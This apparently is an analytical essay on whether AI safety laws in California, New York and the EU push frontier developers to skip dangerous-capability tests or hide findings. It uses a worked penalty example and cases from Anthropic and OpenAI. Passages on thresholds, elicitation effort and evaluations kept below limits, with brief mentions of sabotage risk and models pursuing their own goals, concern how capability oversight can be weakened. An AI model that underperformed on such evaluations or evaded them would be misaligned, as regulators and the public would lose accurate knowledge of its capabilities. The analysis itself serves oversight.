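People in this model already know what they have done, as a driver who hits a parked car does, whereas a developer may need several weeks of testing to discover a dangerous capability. The model therefore shows how to get a developer to report a finding it has already made, but not how to get it to look for one. Pfaff and Sanchirico add that the savings are smaller when violations are hard to discover, because a regulator must keep inspecting firms that report nothing, many of which will have nothing to report because they never looked.

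Larger penalties can also lead people who already have the information to disclose it less often. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied a seller who owes buyers damages if caught withholding its estimate of an asset's value. The seller disclosed less often when the damages or the chance of being caught increased, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing. This effect should be weaker for AI developers, because a fine paid to a government doesn't compensate their customers.

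### A worked example

An example calculation shows how these incentives combine. It goes back to January 2027, before the imagined company has tested whether its model can break into networks. All amounts are invented and in millions of dollars.

The company thinks there is a 0.3 chance that its model is over the threshold. Testing costs 2. Learning that the model is over the threshold is worth 20, because the company can then guard the weights better and avoid an expensive accident. If the model is under the threshold, the test brings no benefit. The duties that follow a declared finding cost 50. If the company hides a finding, it avoids those duties but has a 0.5 chance of being caught and fined. For now, not testing costs nothing.

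With a fine of 1, a company that tests can expect a gain of 0.3 × (20 − 0.5) − 2 = 3.85 if it hides a bad result, and 0.3 × (20 − 50) − 2 = −11 if it discloses one. So it tests and hides any bad result.

If the fine rises to 900, hiding brings 0.3 × (20 − 450) − 2 = −131, far worse than telling. But telling still brings −11, and the company can avoid both losses by not testing. The larger fine therefore prevents concealment by deterring the test, and nobody, including the company, learns what the model can do.

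Finally, with an added expected penalty of 30 for skipping the test, skipping it costs the company 30. Reporting the finding costs 11 and hiding it costs 131, so the company tests and reports what it finds.

| Fine for hiding | Expected penalty for not testing | Test and hide | Test and tell | Don't test | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 3.85 | −11 | 0 | Tests and hides |
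| **900** | 0 | −131 | −11 | 0 | Doesn't test |
| **1** | 30 | 3.85 | −11 | −30 | Tests and hides |
| **900** | 30 | −131 | −11 | −30 | Tests and tells |

A fine for hiding a dangerous result cannot by itself get the company to both test and disclose. The company stops testing once the fine passes about 27, but it would rather disclose than hide a result only if the fine passed 100. A penalty for not testing also fails by itself, because if the fine for hiding stays at 1, the company will run the test and hide the result. Penalties for hiding results therefore need to be combined with a duty to test.

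The penalty for not testing also has to be larger for the models most likely to be dangerous, because a company that already strongly suspects its model is dangerous has the most reason to avoid confirming it. If the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.3, any penalty above 11 is enough. If the chance is 0.95, testing and telling would cost the company 30.5, so it would rather skip the test and pay the penalty of 30.

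Another approach is to reduce what the company loses by reporting a finding. With the higher fine in place, the company would test and report even without a duty to test if a finding cost it less than about 13. Lawmakers can't drop the safeguards, which are the point of the law, but some of the cost may come from lawsuits and bad publicity. If those made up 40 of the 50, removing them would turn the expected loss of 11 into a gain of 1.

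For this reason, participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested legal safe harbours, which limit a company's liability for what it reports. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly expects developers to be more willing to host outside assessors if less of what the assessors find becomes public.

### Which laws require the test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act imposes a duty to test, and the Code of Practice details that duty for signatories. If the imagined company sold its model in Europe without testing it for hacking ability, the company would be in breach even if the model turned out to be harmless.

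A missing test is also easier to catch than a hidden result. An official who finds no hacking test in the company's Model Report can ask why, without knowing what the test would have shown. The official would need a leak, a whistleblower or access to the company's files to discover a hidden result.

Polinsky and Shavell noted that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should make them disclose everything they find, because the duty to disclose could no longer discourage testing. They doubted that regulators know enough to control testing this well. For example, American rules required bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test their products against a flame for 30 minutes, but did not have to test whether the smoke was toxic.

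The Code's state-of-the-art standard does not fix the test in advance, so it can change with the technology, but it leaves much room for argument. The Act's disputed research exemption could also remove the duty for a model that the company never sells.

California and New York require a large frontier developer to run only the tests that its own frontier AI framework promises. If the imagined company promised to run a named set of hacking tests on every new model before its engineers could use it, skipping them would break the law in both states, so the company would have a duty to test much like the European one. If it promised only to evaluate models "as appropriate", it would have a duty to tell but very little duty to test.

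The gap is widest for internal use, where the company can shorten its confidential summary by making fewer assessments, unless it has committed to them in its framework. For a released model, readers of the transparency report may at least notice if hacking isn't among the risks assessed.

Judging by the fines alone, the state laws are more likely to lead companies to hide findings than to skip tests. The fine of 1 in the example is the most California can charge for a single violation, while 900 is the EU's maximum for a company with $30 billion in turnover (3%). The company in the example would therefore hide findings in California and, without Article 55, avoid testing in Europe. But it stops testing once its expected loss from being caught hiding a finding reaches about 13. Losses from lawsuits, departing customers and the resignation of senior researchers could exceed that even where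 the fine is small, and the state laws' weak duty to test would then begin to matter.

A developer could also close the gap through its framework, by treating every new model as over the threshold until tests show otherwise. In the example, a company that skipped the test would then have to pay 50 for safeguards, so it would much rather test, at an expected cost of 11. Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4 came close to this. Neither state requires such a default. The default also makes a clean result very valuable, so a developer might choose tests that its model is likely to pass.

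That problem affects any testing duty that lets the developer design the test. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that sellers who choose their own tests will probably settle on simple pass/fail ones, and that raising the standard for certification would produce better information. Escudé (2023), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, modelled an expert who privately chooses what to investigate and has limited ability to lie about the results. In equilibrium, the expert never deceives the audience and influences it only by choosing what not to learn.

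### Why developers test anyway

One objection is that AI developers were testing for dangerous capabilities, and publishing some of the results, before any of these laws applied. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, although a lower rating would have been less burdensome. A company that behaved like the one in the example would not have taken that precaution.

One reason is that the tests are useful for business. A developer that sells a coding model wants to know how well it finds software flaws, and much the same test shows how well it could exploit them. The developer would pay for most of that work anyway, so the extra cost of a safety test may be small. But removing the testing cost of 2 from the example would reduce the loss from testing and telling only to 9, because most of the loss comes from the cost of the duties.

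Good results can matter more, because business customers may want evidence that a model is safe before they connect it to their own systems, and an insurer may want the same before it covers the developer against lawsuits. The example gave no value to learning that the model is under the threshold. If such a result brought in 16, it would add 0.7 × 16 = 11.2 to the expected value of testing, just enough to make testing and telling worthwhile without a penalty for skipping the test. The same incentive keeps some of Polinsky and Shavell's firms testing under mandatory disclosure. It is weakest when a developer thinks a good result is unlikely.

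Knowing about a danger may also be worth far more than 20. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers benefit from identifying worrying internal uses of their models, because they can act before the problem becomes a serious incident or an enforcement case. The Hugging Face break-in and the lawsuit that followed make this argument easier to believe. In the example, if knowing were worth about 57 and the fine for hiding stayed high, the company would test and disclose the result even without a duty to test. With a fine of 1, it would still hide the result. A developer can use what it learns to protect itself without telling anyone, so this motive supports testing much more than disclosure.

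The economic models also treat a company as a single actor with one aim. Pfaff and Sanchirico deliberately set aside conflicts between managers and staff. At an AI developer, the people who run the tests often took the job because they worry about the dangers, and they may object, resign or go to a regulator if managers cancel the work. A company that wants to recruit such people has to let them test. Its reputation with the public and governments also gives it a reason to test, at least while outsiders are paying attention.

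These motives make it unlikely that a leading developer would stop testing altogether, but they give it less reason to do the last and most expensive part of the work. Suppose the imagined company's model fails to break into the simulated network after a week of attempts. The engineers have learned what they need to sell the product, and customers will accept the result. Another month of testing with better tools might show that the model can break in, and the company would get nothing for its money except a finding that costs it 50.

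## How much room does a developer have to avoid a finding without lying?

If a developer stops testing after a week and reports that its model failed to show a dangerous capability, the report is true, but the decision to stop kept the model below the threshold. Developers make similar choices when they word a threshold, schedule a test, interpret a mixed result or revise their frameworks, and they usually have a respectable reason. The EU Code limits several of these choices, while California and New York mostly leave them to the developer.

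### Wording the threshold

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53, and the document also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU Code. A model reaches the second of its three biology tiers if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. To judge whether assistance is counterfactual, OpenAI compares what novices can do with the model to what they could do without it, using the tools available in 2021.

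Because the date is fixed, OpenAI can't compare each new model with the best one already on sale. If it did, every new model would add only a little, and novices could gain a great deal of help without any single model reaching the tier. But OpenAI still decides how much help counts as "meaningful". It can also choose which novices to test, since it defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and a trial with biology graduates could produce a different result from one with computer science graduates.

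A developer may also have no threshold for a risk. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and publishes no tiers for it, so there is no published tier for a model to reach. SB 53 does not prohibit this, because manipulation is not one of its catastrophic risks, but the Code requires tiers for it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, tells developers to define tiers for every risk they select. OpenAI may have defined tiers for manipulation in the full version of its framework that it gives the AI Office.

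Some developers define a threshold precisely but keep discretion over what to do when a model crosses it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found that xAI's August 2025 framework tied release decisions to benchmark scores. But xAI added that the benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly argued that OpenAI's April 2025 revision was not much of a commitment, because OpenAI had not said how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

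The Code requires tiers to be measurable, so the AI Office has grounds to challenge a word like "meaningful". New York's attorney general could argue that a description using such a word is not "in detail". California's law requires only that the developer describe its approach, and a vague threshold probably satisfies that requirement.

### How hard the testers try

Small differences in method can move a result across a threshold. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a cyberattack on each attempt, and the developer's threshold is a 50% success rate. With one attempt per task, the model is far below the threshold. If testers allow seven independent attempts and count the task as completed if any of them succeeds, the rate rises to 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. With 20 attempts, it is about 88%. The higher figures are more relevant when a criminal can try repeatedly without getting caught.

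In an October 2024 entry in its public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some evaluations had left out basic steps of this kind, including taking the best of several attempts and asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models' capabilities. No law required this disclosure, and an outsider reading only the scores would probably not have noticed the omission.

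A developer can also decide that a model doesn't need the full set of tests. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it skipped a comprehensive capability assessment because it judged that the model was not "notably more capable" than its predecessors. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic relied on automated tests and comparisons with earlier models, and confidently concluded that Sonnet 4.5 did not need the next level of safeguards. Skipping the full assessment saves weeks of work on models that are only slightly better. However, light tests are the most likely to miss an ability that takes effort to draw out, and in this case their results also determined whether the model would be tested more thoroughly.

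Under the Code, light tests cannot replace the full risk assessment before a release, although it relaxes some requirements for a model no more dangerous than one already assessed. Its state-of-the-art standard would also make it hard to defend leaving out a basic technique. In California and New York, leaving one out would break the law only if the developer's framework had promised to use that technique or to meet a standard that implied it.

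OpenAI's framework treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. This gives officials a basis for questioning the company if it relies on a score just below the threshold. But the framework doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular amount of further testing.

### Choosing when to test and when to conclude

Anthropic once had to test its models every three months. It finished one round three days late, then extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter schedule had forced teams to rush. Longer intervals allow better tests, but a dangerous ability can also go unnoticed for longer. METR's template would have developers run lighter tests each time a model's effective compute doubles, a measure that combines raw computing power with improvements in algorithms. It would also require a test before the developer gives a model new tools or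 lets another team use it.

After the test, the developer still decides when it has reached a conclusion. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed. The policy covers risks from misaligned models and from automated research. If staff suspected in March that a model could pose such risks but didn't determine that it could until June, the analysis would be due in July.

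New York's rule for critical safety incidents prevents this kind of delay, because its 72-hour period can start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief. None of the three bodies of law applies a similar rule to threshold findings. The Code comes closest, because a signatory must decide whether the risk is acceptable before it continues to use a model.

How much delay is suspicious depends on the capability. On 18 August 2026, Axios reported OpenAI's statement that Astra might have reached the company's Critical cyber threshold. By 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that it had. Two weeks were enough because testers can run and repeat simulated attacks quickly. Biology studies can take so long that stronger models exist before they end, as Anthropic (2026) noted when explaining its rewritten policy in February. It had supported an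 extensive laboratory trial, and the results remained ambiguous. A six-month wait for a cyber finding would therefore need much more explanation than the same wait for a biology finding.

### Interpreting an inconclusive result

OpenAI decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model may have reached a new tier. Under its framework, a low score on some tests can help rule a tier out, but a high score does not establish that the model has reached it. After a high score, OpenAI considers other evidence, such as expert testing, and makes a "holistic judgment".

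Suppose a model is over the threshold, and each of two independent tests has an 80% chance of showing it. A developer that makes a finding only when both results are high will correctly do so 64% of the time. If it instead retests after a low result and accepts one high result, that rises to 96%. The stricter rule has a legitimate purpose, which is to reduce false alarms. If each test wrongly flags a harmless model 10% of the time, requiring two high results cuts false alarms from 19% to 1%. A developer can honestly choose either rule, but the stricter one raises the chance of missing a dangerous model from 4% to 36%.

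On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. In the same log entry, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model, so the uncertain conclusion saved it less work than it might have.

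Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act assigns the burden of proof, so a developer can treat a model as below the threshold until the evidence shows otherwise. The Code requires a safety margin, which favours caution, but the developer decides how large it is. Anthropic's 2025 policy was stricter than any of them on this point. It allowed a model to go without stronger safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

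### Safeguards without a finding

Precautionary activation lets a developer apply safeguards while the evidence about a model's capabilities is still unclear. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to Claude Opus 4. Each level was a set of safeguards that Anthropic's policy at the time matched to capability thresholds. The ASL-3 safeguards mainly address chemical and biological weapons. They include classifiers that screen requests and answers, rewards for people who find ways around them, and tighter security for the model's weights.

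OpenAI did much the same that July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the system as having High capability in biology and applied the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The two companies have since handled uncertain cases in several ways.

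| Model | Threshold in question | What the developer concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4**, May 2025 | Help with chemical and biological weapons | Could not rule it out | Applied ASL-3 safeguards |
| **ChatGPT agent**, July 2025 | High, biology | No definitive evidence | Applied High safeguards |
| **GPT-5 Thinking**, August 2025 | High, biology | No definitive evidence | Applied High safeguards |
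| **GPT-5.3-Codex**, February 2026 | High, cybersecurity | No definitive evidence | Applied High safeguards against misuse |
| **Claude Opus 4.6**, February 2026 | Automating entry-level AI research | Not crossed, though hard to rule out | Published a sabotage risk report |
| **Astra**, August to September 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | Might have reached it, then had reached it | Tested further and strengthened safeguards |

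The case for precaution is strongest in biology. Nine months after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it still could not show from those tests that the risk was high. If Anthropic had waited for proof, it would have sold several increasingly capable models without the safeguards. Precaution also gives a company less reason to dispute the evidence, since it has already accepted the expense of the safeguards.

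The drawback is that a precautionary decision may not trigger duties or promises that depend on an actual finding. The state reporting duties mostly still apply, because the transparency report and the internal-use summary cover assessments whatever their outcome. A developer that could not rule out a danger should have to include that result. The effect on voluntary promises can be larger. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind had promised to share information with governments when it assessed a model as having reached a threshold. A precautionary decision might not trigger that promise. Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy to notify the US government if a model needed protections stronger than ASL-2, so a precautionary move to ASL-3 should have triggered notification. OpenAI had no written requirement to notify any outside body when a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable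 risk.

A signatory to the EU Code could also treat a model as being in the top tier but argue that the model has not actually reached it, so the signatory need not define a higher tier. The AI Office would still receive the underlying test results in the Model Report.

A developer that doesn't make a finding also gives everyone else a weaker warning. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act, but admitted that its uncertainty made for a weak public case. Others can also easily overlook the difference between a precautionary rating and a finding. The Future of Life Institute recorded GPT-5 Thinking as having reached High, although OpenAI's system card called the rating a precaution.

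The state laws don't require a developer to settle the question later. Anthropic's 2025 policy did require a follow-up assessment, but its purpose was to confirm that the model needed nothing beyond ASL-3, so the original uncertainty could remain. A developer also doesn't have to be equally cautious next time. OpenAI states in its framework that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, but it does not promise to do so again.

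On balance, precaution is much better than waiting for proof, provided the developer can put the safeguards in place. Anthropic described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, but warned that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for more dangerous models alone. A company that couldn't build them would have to make a finding it couldn't act on, deny that the model had reached the threshold, or change its policy.

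### Rewriting the framework

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6. It removed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which had been so hard to rule out. According to GovAI, Anthropic kept only a higher threshold, the ability to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Version 3.0 also dropped the company's implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks without explaining why.

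Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy: its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it could not meet the requirements for the most capable models on its own. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND considered security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to achieve, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

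GovAI reports another justification, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold. Declaring it could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or to pause. This is an unusually clear admission of the problem, although it does not show that Anthropic ever acted on the incentive.

GovAI's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticised the company for going back on its commitments. GovAI worried that other companies would weaken their policies without becoming more transparent, and noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It also thought that a pause would have been a credible warning to the world. But GovAI was less concerned than others about losing the promise to pause, partly because it had already thought a pause unlikely and partly because the promise had always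 been conditional. The old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them.

The rewrite gives Anthropic less reason to deny that it has reached a threshold, but it also reduces the consequences of admitting it. Anthropic's declaration in November that AI was dramatically accelerating its research fits this account, because the threshold no longer required a pause. We can't tell from one case whether Anthropic would have stayed silent under the old rules.

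Anthropic adjusted that threshold again in April, clarifying that AI must double the rate of progress in capabilities and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. The current policy gives an example in which computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would mean about an 81-fold gain in that year. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if progress were steady or slowing, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that the threshold was meant to catch accelerating self-improvement, and that a steady trend might continue. That is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it means AI could be doing most of the research without Anthropic having to declare that the threshold had been met.

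A developer can also change what a finding requires. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to trick the model than to steal it. The EU Code, which Anthropic later signed, expressly requires protection against insiders. OpenAI had loosened its rules in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the revised framework left open the possibility of releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

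SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify material changes to its framework within 30 days, which would seem to discourage quiet revisions. The statute, which Public.Law reproduces online as *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, also requires a yearly review of the framework. But the section does not define a good justification, and nobody has to approve the one a company gives. A company can also apply a new threshold for almost a month before the public learns why it changed. New York's regulator could use its rule-making power to require earlier notice.

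California's 30-day rule also covers only the legal framework, which OpenAI and Anthropic each keep separate from their better-known voluntary policies. OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May and said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Either company can rewrite its voluntary policy without triggering the rule, as long as the change doesn't affect the legal framework. Anthropic has nevertheless published a list of its changes and the reasons for them.

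This separation can also limit a company. OpenAI's legal framework repeats the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical cyber definitions almost word for word as its second and third tiers. If OpenAI weakens those definitions when it rewrites the Preparedness Framework, the old ones will still bind it in California until it amends the legal framework and publishes a justification.

The EU Code requires signatories to explain in a changelog how and why they have updated their frameworks, and to keep those frameworks at least state of the art. The AI Office could therefore ask a company that raises a threshold to defend the new threshold on its merits as well as explain the change.

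### Telling bias from real uncertainty

None of these examples shows that Anthropic or OpenAI deliberately kept a result below a threshold. Motivated reasoning, in which people sincerely prefer the interpretation that suits them, is harder to detect. A single close decision can look the same whether it came from bias or real uncertainty, so an investigator would need to look for patterns across decisions.

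The direction of a company's mistakes may reveal bias. If its close calls were unbiased, later evidence might show that some overestimated the model and others underestimated it. If ten such calls proved wrong, the chance that all ten were underestimates would be about one in a thousand. But testers get better at drawing out abilities over time, so even honest decisions will more often turn out too low than too high. A fair comparison would use only the methods available when the company decided.

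Test records could show whether the company held unwelcome evidence to a higher standard. If staff spent three weeks checking every high score but accepted low scores the same afternoon, they were not treating the evidence equally. The new policy came two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, which looks bad for Anthropic, but a complete rewrite must have begun earlier. The important question is whether staff decided to drop the AI R&D-4 threshold before or after they realised how hard it would be to rule out, and drafts of the policy could help answer it.

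Who makes the judgement also matters, because testers who answer to the managers of a product launch have less freedom to delay it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Even if the newspaper's report were right, it would not establish bias.

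A blind review would be the most direct check. Outside experts would receive the test results and the wording of the threshold, but not the company's name or the consequences it would face from a finding, and would decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. If the experts disagreed among themselves, the uncertainty would be real. If they usually agreed that models had crossed thresholds when the company had judged otherwise, bias or poor judgement would better explain the company's decisions.

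Such a review depends on records the developer holds. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Code requires signatories to document their evaluations and main decisions about risk, keep the documents for at least ten years and give them to the AI Office on request. SB 53 requires a company to keep for five years the information it redacts from its published documents, but this may not include the test logs and drafts a reviewer would need.

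## What does the law charge for hiding a finding?

A developer in California or New York can often lawfully avoid a threshold finding by setting a lenient threshold or ending its tests early. But once it has made the finding, hiding it may break the law. Both states ban false statements about catastrophic risk. California's maximum penalty for one is $1 million, which a leading developer earns in minutes. Lawsuits by investors, customers and victims could cost far more.

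### What the bans on false statements cover

Section 22757.12(e) of SB 53 bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such a statement about whether they are following their frontier AI frameworks. The bans do not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Section 1421(4) of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same bans and the same exception.

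The wording covers any statement, so on its face it applies to confidential summaries and executives' interviews as well as published reports. But it leaves two gaps. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue are forbidden to lie about catastrophic risk, yet neither state's penalty clause applies to them. The legal research institute LawAI points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that the definition of catastrophic risk also excludes cyberattacks that a person directs. A lie about how much a model helps human hackers might therefore break the law only if it misrepresented the developer's compliance with its framework.

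Suppose three large frontier developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each release a model that can break into a well-defended network with no human help. Each developer has a cyber threshold at exactly that level.

Alder's safety committee finds that its model has reached the threshold, but the company's transparency report states that the model is below it. This false statement is a clear violation, and Alder could not claim good faith. Alder has probably also broken its framework by releasing the model without the promised safeguards, and it has failed to publish a compliant report. Neither law explains how to count violations. If a court counted three, California could seek up to $3 million, and New York could seek up to $7 million if the court treated one as a first violation and the other two as later ones.

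Birch ran two hacking tests under its framework. The model failed one and succeeded in the other, and Birch's report describes only the test the model failed. Every sentence in the report is true, but the report is still "misleading" because it would give readers the wrong idea. Birch has also broken its duty in both states to summarise its assessments and their results. The good-faith exception applies only to the bans on false statements, so it would not excuse the missing result.

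Birch would have a better case if the successful test had been an informal experiment outside its framework, because it would not have had to report the result. Even then, it could not write that it had found no sign of the ability. If Birch had instead honestly reported that the model was below the threshold and discovered its mistake a year later, SB 53 would not expressly require it to correct the old statement, but repeating that statement would be a violation.

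Cedar's testers gave the model one attempt at each task, and when it failed, they sincerely concluded that it was below the threshold. The exception requires Cedar's statement to be reasonable as well as sincere, so the quality of the tests matters. If Cedar's framework had promised repeated attempts with hacking tools, Cedar would struggle to defend its conclusion as reasonable, and it would have broken the framework anyway. If the framework had promised less, Cedar could argue that it had tested the model as it told the public it would. It would have been safest for Cedar to report only that the model failed on a single attempt, because that is true however capable the model is.

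California's lawmakers added the exception shortly before the bill passed, in the same round of amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025). Industry groups still objected that this was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The exception is sensible, because without it a developer would risk a penalty whenever it wrongly concluded that a model lacked a dangerous capability, and might publish as little as the law allowed. But it also gives Cedar a stronger defence the less its staff knew about the weaknesses of their tests.

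### Fines compared with revenue and the cost of delay

Private parties cannot sue for these penalties in either state. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law Governor Hochul originally signed set these limits at $10 million and $30 million, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

New York's regulator can also fine large frontier developers $1,000 a day for false information in the disclosure statement they must file. The regulator decides what the statement must contain. If it asked developers to list their threshold findings, a false answer could add $365,000 a year to any other penalty.

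The EU's limit is much higher. Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include breaking the relevant rules, refusing a request for information or access to a model, and supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The Commission can fine a provider for refusing a request even if it has done nothing else wrong, as Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* when these powers took effect in August.

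The clause on misleading information is next to the clause on information requests, so it probably covers only answers to those requests. If officials asked Birch for all its hacking tests and it sent only the failure, the answer would be incomplete and Birch could be fined. A false Model Report that nobody had requested might fall outside this clause, but the Commission could use it as evidence that the developer had not properly assessed or mitigated the risk under Article 55.

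Article 101 has no good-faith exception. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so it could fine Cedar for careless testing. It must also give the company a hearing before fining it, and keep the fine proportionate.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximum** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
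| **Who acts** | Attorney general, through a court | Attorney general, through a court | The Commission, with review by the Court of Justice |
| **Honest mistakes in a statement** | No penalty if the statement was also reasonable | Same as California | Fine possible if the company was negligent |
| **Time to earn the maximum at $65 billion a year** | 8 minutes | 8 minutes, or 24 for a later violation | 11 days, if turnover was the same the year before |

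The $65 billion is Anthropic's approximate annualized revenue in July 2026, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Annualized figures scale a recent period up to a full year, so they overstate what a fast-growing company has earned. Martin Cid Magazine's *Anthropic files to go public* reported that Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion for the second quarter, after $4.8 billion in the first.

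Fast growth also weakens the European fine, because the limit is based on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's 2025 turnover was presumably below its year-end rate of $9 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 probably could not have exceeded $270 million. If its 2026 turnover came to $45 billion, the limit in 2027 would be $1.35 billion. Even that would be only about 1% of the $131 billion the company had on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

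A delayed release could easily cost more than the state penalties. Suppose a finding delayed a model by a month and the developer lost 5% of that month's revenue as customers turned to competitors. With annual revenue of $65 billion, the developer would lose about $270 million, or 270 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. It would save money by hiding the finding even if it were certain to pay that maximum. A European fine of $1.35 billion would outweigh the delay if the chance of paying it were above about 20%. The 5% is a guess, and the delay would be cheaper if customers waited for the new model. But the loss would have to fall below 0.02% of the month's revenue before a single $1 million penalty cost more than the delay.

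### Claims by investors, customers and victims

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both preserve remedies under other laws, so their penalty limits do not cap the total a developer might pay.

Investors may claim the largest sums. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as part of registering its shares under the Securities Act of 1933. That law lets buyers sue if a registration statement, when it took effect, contained a material falsehood or omitted a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If investors paid $60 billion for newly offered shares, roughly the size of the offering Anthropic planned, and the price fell 10% because a hidden finding came out, they could claim about $6 billion, or 6,000 times California's maximum.

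A general warning may not protect the company. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But the federal appeals court that covers California has allowed claims over filings that presented a risk as hypothetical after it had already materialised. A company would therefore risk such a claim if it knew its model had crossed a threshold but warned only that some future model might.

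A commentary in The State of AI argues that this liability changes what Anthropic's warnings mean. Talking about existential risk had helped to distinguish the company's brand, but statements in a prospectus have legal consequences. Mowshowitz thought the filing still played down the danger considerably, despite the threat of lawsuits.

Securities law is also a poor substitute for a duty to warn the public. A finding matters under it only if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and some investors might welcome news that a model was exceptionally good at hacking. Once a company's shares are trading, investors suing for fraud usually have to prove intent or recklessness. The US Supreme Court held in 2024 that pure silence does not support the most common type of claim, although a half-truth like Birch's can support one.

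California's Unfair Competition Law gives customers some protection by banning unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person misled. If Alder's false report misled 10,000 business customers, counting this way would make the maximum $25 million. Because the law covers conduct that other statutes make unlawful, it might also apply to a smaller developer, which SB 53 forbids from lying but does not penalise for it.

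Victims of an attack could sue for negligence. They would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. The developer would probably blame the criminal who used its model, and the RAISE Act expressly preserves developers' right to argue that someone else was responsible. A threshold finding would weaken this argument.

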